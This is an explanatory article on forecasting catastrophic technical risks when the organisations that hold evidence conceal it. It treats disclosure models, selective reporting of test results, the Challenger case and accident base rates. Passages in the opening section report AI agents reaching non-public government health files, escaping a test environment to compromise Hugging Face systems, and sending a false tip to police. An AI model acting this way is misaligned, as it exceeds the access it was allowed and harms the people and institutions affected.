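# Forecasting and planning when information about catastrophic technical risks is concealed

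## What is concealed, by whom and from whom

Forecasting a catastrophic technical risk means estimating how likely a reactor, a pathogen, a piece of software or an AI system is to cause harm on a very large scale. There have been few such disasters, so forecasters rely on smaller signs such as faults, near misses and test results. Most of these first appear inside the organisation that runs the technology, which chooses, within the limits of the law, which of them to publish. A reactor operator keeps its own fault records, a software company knows of vulnerabilities it has not yet fixed, and an AI developer has test results for systems that outsiders cannot use.

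The *holder* is the company, laboratory or government body that has such evidence and decides what to release. An *outsider* sees only what the holder releases or fails to hide. Some outsiders are forecasters, who estimate the probability of an event. Others are planners, who have to decide what to do about it, such as whether to stock a vaccine, fund an inspection team or take a computer system offline. A hidden fact matters to a forecaster whenever it would change the estimate, but it matters to a planner only when it would change the decision.

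### Four states of knowledge

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little human oversight, reached non-public files as well as public ones. The Straits Times reported the later events in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. In July other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then reviewed its agents' past activity, some 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag material for people to check, and found the Medicare breach in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. By mid-October the breach was public, Australia's prime minister had criticised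 the delay, and Singapore was asking AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.

At the end of August, a hypothetical forecaster has to estimate the probability that an AI agent from a leading developer has already entered a government system without permission. A hypothetical planner in another country's health ministry has to decide, partly based on that estimate, whether to close a similar portal for a security check. The event has already happened and OpenAI knows about it, but the company has not yet told even the government whose portal it was.

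The breach passed through four states of knowledge, and most evidence about technical risk is in one of them at any given time.

*Known to nobody.* According to the company, the evidence lay from June until August in stored data that no one had examined. A fact can be unknown even when the holder has every record needed to establish it. It can also be unknown because no record exists. A developer's own tests sometimes miss what a system can do, and then neither the developer nor anyone else has evidence of the danger.

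*Known to the holder alone.* This lasted from August to 10 September. For AI in general, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, lists what developers know and others do not: which data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed on internal evaluations. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. An outsider who does not know what data a model was trained on is missing a fact about the risk, because filtering that data can keep the model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Outsiders also cannot easily produce the evidence themselves by repeating the experiment, as doubters do in many sciences, because Bengio and colleagues point out that it costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

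*Known to the holder and a regulator.* After 10 September the Australian government knew too. It was more the injured party than a regulator, but everyone else was in much the same position as if a regulator had known. The United States and Britain have arrangements to evaluate some AI models before release, and their evaluators may not pass on what they learn. Outsiders can at least watch what the informed government does.

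Evidence reaches the public in several ways. The holder or a regulator may publish it, or a law may require its publication. Staff may also talk. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, an IBTimes UK article, relays an account from the news site Axios, to which more than two dozen sources described unreleased models. Occasionally outsiders find the evidence first. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a case in which the research lab Transluce traced failed hacking attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June and reported them to Ottawa in September, but could not confidently link them to OpenAI.

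The dates of an incident and its disclosure do not show when the developer learned of it. The Associated Press timeline also records that a model made by Anthropic, another AI developer, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026, and that the company disclosed this on 9 October. An outsider cannot tell from those dates how much of the twelve weeks in between passed before the company knew about the incident, and how much passed while it knew but had not yet disclosed it. Delays in detection and delays in disclosure call for different remedies.

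The AI industry is young and has no settled practices for disclosing risks. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including how developers acquire data, secure their systems and test models before release. More than a year later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an incident.

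### Why holders conceal

A holder's *disclosure rule* is the pattern that determines which findings it discloses. The holder may choose the rule or a law may impose it, and few holders write theirs down. Outsiders usually have to guess the rule from the motive behind it, so motives matter even to someone with no interest in assigning blame.

The most common motive for concealment is to protect trade secrets. A firm that has found a better method loses its advantage if rivals learn it. In AI, this motive now extends to whole models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason to keep that model to itself. A firm with this motive hides its methods whether the news about them is good or bad, so its silence about how something works is little evidence either way about danger. It publishes the results that help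 to sell the product, so an outsider cannot validly average these favourable scores as if they were a random sample.

Fear of liability leads holders to conceal information more selectively. A holder who expects lawsuits, fines or the loss of a licence hides bad news but has good reason to publish reassuring news. Outsiders can mistake this motive for the first one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and the model's security, but add that this privacy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. They also note that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. If so, withholding that information also makes claims against a company harder to prove.

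National security secrecy tends to cover whole subjects. A defence ministry that classifies a programme withholds its failures, its successes and much routine material, so outsiders will often be wrong if they take the silence as a sign of disaster or as a sign that all is well. States can also gain from leaving others unsure. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, suggests that this may be one reason the superpowers kept some ambiguity in their strategic postures during the Cold War, since a threat to risk war works only while nobody can be certain how a crisis would end.

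Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote that paper to catalogue the ways in which true information can do harm. An *information hazard*, in his definition, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition is wide enough to take in trade secrets and military secrets, seen from the side of whoever stands to lose by their release. What it adds to the list of motives is the holder who keeps quiet to protect third parties, and three of Bostrom's categories show how differently such a holder may behave:

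- A *data hazard* lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The holder can announce the finding and leave out the sequence.
- An *idea hazard* exists without any details. The bare demonstration that something is possible, a nuclear bomb for instance, makes it likelier that others will try and succeed. Here the holder has to withhold the finding itself.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing. An adversary faces a long list of possible ways to do harm, and public worry about one of them shortens the search. A holder who takes this seriously may decline to discuss even what is already in print.

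Under this rule, as under fear of liability, the worst findings are the least likely to be disclosed, though here the holder may be acting in good faith. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort infers that the secret is worth having. A careful holder therefore has some reason to be equally quiet about harmless work in the same field. To the extent that this works, well-meaning outsiders also learn less from the holder's silence.

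Real disclosure rules mix these motives. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told reporters in October 2026 that the company contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. For findings from its review of past activity, the company lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if the organisation declines. A count of named victims therefore includes only organisations that agreed to be named, in cases where OpenAI was confident that it had identified an incident.

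### Concealment that nobody intends

The concealment described so far is deliberate, which fits the philosopher Sissela Bok's definition of secrecy as "intentional concealment of information". *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy*, a study of how companies justify keeping plans for job cuts secret, starts from that definition. But evidence also goes missing in organisations where no one is hiding anything. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the structure of an organisation, and of its relations with its regulators, keeps people from knowing and understanding what goes on in the workplace.

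Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. According to *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold could affect the rubber seals between the booster segments and advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. It was 36°F at liftoff, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members. Vaughan went through interviews, hearing transcripts and a large archive of NASA and contractor documents, and concluded that managers had followed the rules on passing safety concerns upward. Most people had come to believe that the managers knowingly broke those rules. Vaughan denies that anyone hid the booster problem, though not that there was pressure to launch.

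The problem still stayed hidden, for reasons that would apply in any large organisation. Units see little of each other's work, and specialists write in language that even nearby colleagues may not follow. When rules send every document to everyone, the documents pile up unread, and the executive summaries that replace them leave things out. NASA had foreseen some of this and held a formal review before each launch, in which people from outside the working group challenged its analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers depended on briefings from the engineers responsible for each component and could challenge only what those engineers showed them. For years the booster group presented the damage it found as an acceptable risk, with supporting numbers, and its superiors came to believe this.

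On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone, with no video. The contractor's side left the call to confer, then returned and recommended launching. Its engineers still objected, but people at the other two sites did not know this. Nor did the engineers know that people at those sites had been expecting a cancellation. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers used data that had been available to the working group to plot booster damage against temperature for all the launches. The chart, which the group had never drawn, showed a clear relation.

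An outsider would not have learned much by asking NASA about the boosters. In December 1985, its top administrators could sincerely have said that the boosters were an acceptable risk. A leader's statement that the organisation knows of no serious problem is evidence about what has reached the leader. Its value depends on how reliably bad news reaches the top, and news of slow, ambiguous problems like the boosters' is probably the least likely to get there.

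### How much a report should change a forecast

The standard tool for revising a probability is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The probability that a forecaster gives a claim before taking new evidence into account is the *prior*, and the one that comes after is the *posterior*. The rule connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

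The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a type of reactor valve has a dangerous design defect. The operator then publishes a notice that an inspection found a crack in one of these valves, but gives no cause. An inspection finds a crack with probability 0.6 if the design is defective and, because of ordinary wear, with probability 0.1 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the odds of a defect rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a posterior probability of 40%.

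This calculation assumes that the operator publishes every crack it finds. Without that assumption, the chance of seeing a report splits into two factors:

P(report) = P(the evidence exists) × P(the holder releases it, if it exists)

The forecaster has to work out this product twice, once supposing the claim true and once supposing it false, and the likelihood ratio is the first result divided by the second. With the inspection figures unchanged, four disclosure rules give these answers:

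| What the operator publishes | P(report) if the design is defective | P(report) if it is sound | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every crack | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 6 | 40% |
| Half of all cracks, whatever the cause | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
| Mostly cracks from ordinary wear, for fear of liability | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1.3 | 13% |
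| All cracks that suggest a defect and few others, as a law might require | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 30 | 77% |

The forecaster reads the same notice in all four rows. If an operator discards half its findings at random, a report that does appear supports the same inference as it would under full publication. Concealment distorts the inference when release depends on whether the claim is true. A forecaster who assumes full publication will then overreact to the notice if the third row applies and underreact if the fourth does. Outsiders will not know the exact release probabilities, but a rough judgement about the motive for concealment is often enough to tell which row is closest.

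The first factor needs as much care as the second, because evidence exists only if someone has looked for it. An operator who suspects a defect and therefore inspects less will have less to publish, and can then publish all of it with a clear conscience. More openness raises only the second factor. Raising the first requires inspections, tests and people with time to read the results. A law requiring OpenAI in July 2026 to publish every breach it knew of would not have revealed the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not know of it then.

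## What silence and selected reports tell an outsider

The valve example began with a notice the operator had published. Often the operator publishes nothing, or only a few favourable results, and the outsider has to infer what the missing findings probably were. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly in cases where sellers know more than buyers about the goods. They first concluded that buyers should treat silence as the worst possible news.

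### Why silence can mean the worst

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie about the number. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers therefore assume the lowest number that a statement allows, and a seller who expects this does best to state the true number.

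The same reasoning applies to safety findings. In an invented example, each reactor operator holds a verified safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). All five grades are equally likely, and every operator wants outsiders to think its reactor is safe.

1. Suppose that all operators stay silent. Outsiders guess the average grade, 3, so an operator with a 4 or a 5 does better by publishing.
2. The silent operators now have grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2. An operator with a 3 does better by publishing.
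3. Grades 1 and 2 remain, with an average of 1.5, so an operator with a 2 publishes.
4. Only operators with a 1 are still silent, and outsiders who hear nothing can infer a 1.

Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman facing a buyer or a regulated firm facing its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best response is to disclose everything. The argument does not depend on competition. Grossman chose a single seller who will never deal with the buyer again, because such a seller has the most reason to mislead.

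If the argument held everywhere, concealment would hardly matter to forecasters. It depends on several conditions:

- The holder has the evidence, and outsiders know that it does.
- The holder can prove what it discloses and cannot lie. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. An AI system's score on a named test resembles the count, and a general claim that the system is safe resembles the promise.
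- Disclosure costs the holder nothing. A trade secret or an information hazard breaks this condition.
- The holder gains whenever outsiders think better of it, and so gains from proving a good finding.
- There is a worst case for outsiders to fall back on.
- Outsiders draw the right inference from silence, and the holder expects them to.

Holders of information gain from proving it less often than one might expect. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist exactly how much she values a good. She has no reason to, because the monopolist would then charge her that amount. Ali and colleagues find that when the holder never gains from full disclosure, and some further technical conditions hold, almost any outcome between complete silence and complete openness can be stable. A government may be in a similar position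 if an adversary would exploit exact knowledge of its strength. Iraq's ambiguity before 2003 about weapons it no longer had may be an example.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) explains why outsiders can infer the worst from silence only if there is a worst possible finding. If findings can be worse without limit, some holder will always have a finding slightly worse than whatever outsiders take silence to mean, and will gain by staying silent. A five-point grade has a lowest score, but the only limit on the harm from an engineered pathogen is the number of people alive, and no planner can act as if everyone will die each time a laboratory publishes nothing.

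Grossman also considered quality that nobody can verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can still offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An outsider might apply this reasoning to a company that refuses to accept liability for accidents. The inference is weak for catastrophic risks because the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so its promise to pay would be worth little even if its product were safe.

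### When the holder may know nothing

For technical risks, the condition that most often fails is that outsiders know the holder has the evidence. In July 2026, before OpenAI had found the Medicare breach, outsiders could not have told it apart from a company that was hiding a breach.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether managers have any information, so managers who withhold bad news can be mistaken for managers with no news.

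A simple version of this model gives an exact answer. Let safety be a number *x* that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder knows *x* with probability *q* and otherwise knows nothing. An informed holder can prove the value of *x* or stay silent, but an uninformed holder must stay silent because it cannot prove its ignorance. Every holder wants outsiders' estimate of *x* to be as high as possible, so an informed holder discloses whenever *x* exceeds *t*, the estimate that outsiders form after silence.

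Silence then has two possible sources. With probability 1 − *q* the holder is uninformed, and average safety is 1/2. With probability *qt* the holder knows that *x* is below *t* and hides it, and average safety is *t*/2. The estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two, and it has to equal *t*:

[(1 − *q*) × 1/2 + *qt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*] = *t*

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

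(1 − *q*)(1 − 2*t*) = *qt*²

Adding (1 − *q*)*t*² to both sides turns this into

(1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)² = *t*²

Now let *s* be the square root of 1 − *q*. Taking square roots gives *s*(1 − *t*) = *t*, so

*t* = *s* / (1 + *s*)

If *q* = 0.75, then *s* = 0.5 and the threshold *t* is 1/3, so informed holders disclose safety levels above 1/3 and hide those below it. The chance of silence, (1 − *q*) + *qt*, simplifies to *s*, and the share of silent holders who are hiding something is 1 − *s*.

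| Chance that the holder is informed (*q*) | Threshold for disclosure (*t*) | Chance of silence (*s*) | Share of silent holders who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Full unraveling occurs only when *q* reaches 1, and disclosure approaches it slowly as *q* rises. Even when 99% of holders are informed, informed holders with the worst 9% of findings stay silent. These findings matter most to a planner who worries about catastrophe. Before hearing anything, the planner assigns a 5% probability to a safety level below 0.05. After silence, that probability rises to 10% if *q* is 0.75 and to 50% if *q* is 0.99.

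A holder's response to a scare can also reveal what it knew beforehand. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news about a firm from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, they had probably been withholding it. The model above shows why. Suppose *q* is 0.75 and a holder knows that *x* is 0.3. It stays silent because outsiders who hear nothing estimate *x* at 1/3. If outsiders then discover that *x* is at most 0.5, their estimate after silence falls to 1/6, and the holder gains by proving 0.3. An outsider who sees a company answer an alarming news story with a reassuring test result should check the date of the test. If the test is older than the story, the company withheld the result while silence served it better, and it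 may be withholding others.

All this assumes that the holder wants to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth. Hummel and colleagues also studied holders whose interests are closer to their audience's. They predict that a manager who cares only about the share price will withhold extremely bad news and disclose moderately bad news, while a manager who broadly wants what investors want will do the opposite. They say the second prediction has not yet been tested empirically. If it holds for technical risks, silence is more reassuring about the worst outcomes, and less reassuring about ordinary faults, when the holder's own staff would be among the victims, as at a reactor.

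### How the same silence can alarm or reassure

Forecasters usually want the probability of a particular claim, such as that a risk is severe. Let *p* be the prior probability of the claim, and *q* the chance that the holder knows whether it is true. Let *b* be the chance that the holder releases bad news it knows, and *g* the chance that it releases good news it knows. If the risk is severe, the outsider hears something with probability *qb* and nothing with probability 1 − *qb*. If the risk is not severe, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − *qg*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after silence is

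*p*(1 − *qb*) / [*p*(1 − *qb*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *qg*)]

Four invented cases, all with a prior of 10%, give very different answers:

| Holder | *q* | *b* | *g* | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that tests thoroughly and publishes mostly good news | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27% |
| The same company, if it has hardly tested | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 12% |
| A ministry that classifies good and bad findings alike | any | equal to *g* | equal to *b* | 10% |
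| An operator that obeys a duty to report bad news and never reports good news | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 3% |

Silence should raise an outsider's estimate of the risk when the outsider had reason to expect good news. The company that tests thoroughly would probably have announced that its product was safe if it was, so the missing announcement nearly triples the probability of a severe risk. If the company has done little testing, it had little to announce, and its silence barely changes the forecast. The ministry would have stayed silent whether or not the risk was severe, so its silence carries no information. The operator under the reporting duty would probably have reported a severe problem, so its silence makes one less likely.

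The formula also implies that silence cannot multiply or divide the odds by more than 1/(1 − *q*), whatever *b* and *g* are. With *q* at 0.2 the limit is 1.25, so a prior of 10% can rise to 12% at most. With *q* at 0.8 the limit is 5, so the same prior can move to anywhere between 2% and 36%. A forecaster who doesn't know why a company is silent can often still judge whether it has looked for the problem, and sometimes that is enough to show that the silence should barely change the forecast.

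Silence is less reassuring when the forecaster doubts that the operator obeys its duty to report. If the forecaster thinks the operator is equally likely to obey or to report nothing at all, the chance of silence when the risk is severe is the average of 0.28 and 1, or 0.64. The posterior probability of severe risk is then 7%, compared with 3% under full trust. Uncertainty about the motive for silence also weakens the inference. If the holder of the information is equally likely to be the company that publishes mostly good news or the obedient operator, the alarming and reassuring readings nearly cancel, and the posterior is 9%.

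Secrecy about an information hazard pushes *b* towards zero, and the effect on outsiders then depends on *g*. Suppose a laboratory investigates whether a certain change would make a virus more dangerous, and an outsider initially puts the probability at 10%. The laboratory has a 0.8 probability of learning the answer. If it publishes 90% of harmless results and no dangerous ones, its silence should raise the outsider's estimate to 28%. Would-be attackers can make the same calculation. When merely knowing that something is possible is hazardous, withholding only the dangerous results reveals part of that information.

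The laboratory can prevent this by publishing no harmless results on the subject either. With *b* and *g* both at zero, silence leaves everyone's estimate at 10%. But outsiders then never learn that a harmless change is harmless, which they would have learned with probability 0.72 under the selective policy. The laboratory also has to adopt this blanket policy before it finds anything, since a sudden gap in a team's publications can itself suggest a discovery.

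Companies may also withhold good news for less admirable reasons. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), an experimental study of disclosure, builds on earlier theory that includes several such reasons. A firm may hold back a good result because publishing it would make later silence harder to explain. A drug company that fears litigation may keep quiet about possible health risks and, as a side effect, become less willing to publish reassuring results. Both reasons lower *g*, so an outsider who assumes that companies always publish good news will be more alarmed by their silence than they should be.

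The hypothetical forecaster of August 2026 can apply the same formula to OpenAI. Until the company found the Medicare breach, *q* was close to zero and its silence was almost uninformative. After that, its silence would have been informative only if the company would already have announced a clean result had it found no breach. Outsiders had little reason to expect such an announcement while the review was unfinished.

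### How people read silence in experiments

Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether people reason correctly about silence, as this section has so far assumed. Their 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, took part at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the subjects at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5 for each pair, with all five equally likely. One subject, the sender, saw the number and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Everyone knew the rules, so the theory predicts full unraveling, in which senders report every number from 2 up and receivers guess 1 when they hear nothing.

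In some sessions the subjects kept the same role throughout and were not told the results of any round. In others they switched roles at random, again without feedback. In a third group they switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own payoff after every round.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
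| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Average unreported number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average unreported number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, as the theory predicts, but they hid most of their 2s. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when they heard nothing. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked senders what receivers had guessed on average after silence. Senders in fixed roles estimated 2.27, close to the actual average of 2.24. Given how receivers guessed, senders earned more by hiding low numbers.

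Subjects who switched roles made the same mistake, so having withheld numbers themselves did not lead them to suspect others of it. In a further task with payoffs ten times as large, receivers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Jin and colleagues also showed some subjects how often senders in their session had reported each number. In the next five rounds, guesses after silence did not fall, and if anything rose slightly.

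The remedy that worked was immediate feedback on each guess. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, the average guess was within 0.04 of the average unreported number. Jin and colleagues point out that people rarely get such feedback when buying houses and cars because they buy them so seldom. Forecasters of catastrophic risks are worse off, since they may wait years to learn what a silent company knew, or never learn it. Their errors about silence will probably be more like those of the subjects who got no feedback.

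Extreme scepticism would also have served receivers badly. Without feedback, a receiver who always guessed 1 after silence would have been about three quarters of a point too low on average, whereas the average guess was too high by a smaller amount. Guessing 1, as the theory advises, is right only if senders follow the theory too, and these senders hid many 2s and some 3s. An outsider therefore needs to estimate what holders actually withhold.

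Jin and colleagues estimated how far each receiver ignored the sender's choice of whether to report a number. Most receivers either allowed for that choice almost fully or treated an unreported number almost as a random draw. If forecasters divide in the same way, few of them may hold a view near the average forecast after a company stays silent.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tests whether a visible gap in a report makes people more suspicious. It compares a similar game with one number to a version with two independent numbers, in which the sender could report both, one or neither. In theory, a sender who reports only one of the two must be hiding a 1. Farina and Leccese expected receivers to work this out more easily when they saw one number next to a blank. Senders expected this too, and reported 33% of their 1s and 2s in the two-number game, against 17% in the one-number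 game. But receivers did not become more sceptical. In both games, their guesses for unreported numbers stayed close to 3, the average of the five possible numbers.

Receivers therefore did better in the two-number game only because senders overestimated them. An AI developer that publishes its system's results on computer hacking but leaves out biology might likewise worry more about the omission than its readers do. Farina and Leccese connect the receivers' failure to research on contingent reasoning, or working through what would have happened in each possible case. People do this better when the presentation of a problem directs their attention to every case. The formula for silence similarly directs attention to both cases, because filling in *b* and *g* requires asking what the holder would have published if the news had been bad and if it had been good. Neither experiment tested whether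 this improves real forecasts.

### When the holder chooses what to learn

In both experiments the computer gave the sender the information, but a real holder also decides what to find out. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 paper by the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in which sellers may avoid testing a product so that nobody can later demand the results. So *q* may be lower when the problem is severe, and then silence is suspicious even from a company that publishes everything it knows.

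*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) analyses an information holder who privately chooses how rigorous a test to run. The paper's example concerns an abstract claim, but it fits a developer that wants outsiders to believe a system is safe. The developer and outsiders both initially think there is a 25% probability that it is safe. The developer can say nothing or produce a certificate proving that, given its test result, the probability of safety is at least 50%. Its payoff is 1 if outsiders then assign safety a probability of at least 40%, and 3 if they assign at least 80%.

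If outsiders could watch the testing, the developer would choose a test after which a good result means 80% and a bad result means 0%. A good result would have probability 0.25/0.8, or 31%, and the developer's expected gain would be 0.94. When testing is private, this plan fails because the developer could quietly switch to a laxer test whose good result means only 70%. The certificate would look the same, and the developer would obtain it 36% of the time instead of 31%. Outsiders foresee this, and the developer has the same incentive to loosen the test at every level above 50%. In equilibrium, outsiders read the certificate as meaning exactly 50%, the weakest evidence that qualifies, and the developer runs a test just strict enough to meet that standard. Its expected gain drops to 0.5.

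Outsiders in this equilibrium learn everything the developer has found out, but they still learn less than they would if testing were public, because the developer chooses a weaker test in private. Private testing also hurts the developer, which benefits from being able to prove more. If a second certificate proves a probability of at least 90%, the developer tests to that standard and its expected gain rises to 0.83.

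A new way to prove claims can also hurt the holder of the information. Escudé describes settings in which outsiders who know that the holder could prove good news begin to doubt its claims of ignorance. At the other extreme, if the holder can prove a claim only by showing that it is certainly true, it does best to investigate fully and report what it finds. That result assumes that testing is free and can settle the question. Tests of a reactor design or an AI model seldom can, so if an outsider demands certainty, safe and unsafe developers will usually both stay silent.

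### Reading a selection of test results

A holder with many results can publish some and withhold the rest. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In one version of the model, he reports the most favourable. According to Ali and colleagues, the informed party in a 1986 paper by Milgrom and John Roberts can also make any true statement, however vague. In work published in 1994, Hyun Song Shin added uncertainty about how much the informed party knows. Hummel and colleagues summarise the outcome as the informed party revealing good news and suppressing bad news.

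The strength of published test results as evidence depends heavily on how the developer selected them. In an invented example, a developer publishes four safety tests, all of which its system passed. A safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. A forecaster who ignores selection would calculate that the four passes favour safety by (0.9/0.5)⁴, or 10.5 to 1, and would go from 50% to 91% confidence that the system is safe.

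Now suppose the outsider learns that the developer ran ten tests. The developer's summary has room for four results, and the developer reports only passes whenever there are at least four. A safe system gets at least four passes out of ten almost every time, and an unsafe system does so with probability 0.83. Four published passes therefore favour safety by only 1.2 to 1, and should raise the outsider's probability that the system is safe from 50% to 55%.

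If the developer instead publishes every pass, the same four true results mean that the other six of the ten tests failed. A safe system produces exactly four passes with probability 210 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶, and an unsafe one with probability 210 × 0.5¹⁰. The evidence therefore counts against safety by about 1,490 to 1, and the forecaster's probability that the system is safe falls from 50% to below 0.1%.

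Suppose a developer publishes four passes and outsiders know that it ran ten tests. By the unraveling argument, they should treat the six missing results as failures, because a developer with seven passes would gain by showing all seven. That conclusion is too harsh if a regulator's form or an industry custom limits the number of results. Earlier reports can help outsiders judge whether such a limit applies. If the developer has always published exactly four results, outsiders can infer little about the other six, but if the number has varied, the missing results are probably failures.

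Often the outsider does not know how many tests there were. Where the developer publishes four passes whenever it has them, the evidence weakens quickly as the number of tests grows:

| Tests run | Chance of at least four passes if safe | Chance of at least four passes if unsafe | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 2.9 to 1 |
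| 8 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.2 to 1 |

One unpublished test removes more than half the force of the evidence. If a forecaster thinks four tests and ten tests are equally likely, the correct method is to average the probabilities of the report before dividing. A safe system yields the report with probability 0.83, the average of 0.66 and 1.00, and an unsafe one with probability 0.45, the average of 0.06 and 0.83. The odds in favour of safety are therefore only 1.9 to 1. Averaging the separate odds, 10.5 and 1.2, would wrongly give about 5.9 to 1. In this example, the number of tests run matters more to the forecast than any of the four published results, and disclosing it would reveal no trade secret or dangerous detail.

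## Estimating how many accidents and near misses go unreported

A forecaster who reads four published test results may not know how many tests the developer ran. Counting accidents poses a similar problem, because the count leaves out any that outsiders never heard about.

Forecasts usually start with a count of past events. If outsiders know of 12 fires at one type of laboratory in 20 years, the *base rate*, or average frequency in the past, appears to be 0.6 fires a year. That figure is right only if outsiders learned of every fire. The *reporting probability*, or *r*, is the chance that outsiders ever learn of an event that happened. If *r* is 0.3, the 12 known fires are about 30% of the total, so there were probably about 40 fires, or 2 a year.

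### When there are no known accidents

For the worst kinds of accident, the known count is often zero. A forecaster can still work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose that accidents happen independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in *n* years is then e^(−λ*n*). The higher the rate, the less likely a long quiet period becomes, so the forecaster looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

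e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, which gives λ = 3/*n* (to one decimal place, 3.0)

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly accident rate after a period with no accidents. The limit is three divided by the number of years, so after 20 years without an accident it is 0.15 a year, or about one accident every seven years. The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one accident in that time.

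The calculation changes if only a share *r* of accidents becomes known. Known accidents then happen at the lower rate of *r*λ, the chance of hearing about none is e^(−*r*λ*n*), and the limit becomes

λ = 3/(*rn*)

| Reporting probability (*r*) | Upper limit on the yearly rate after 20 years with no known accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
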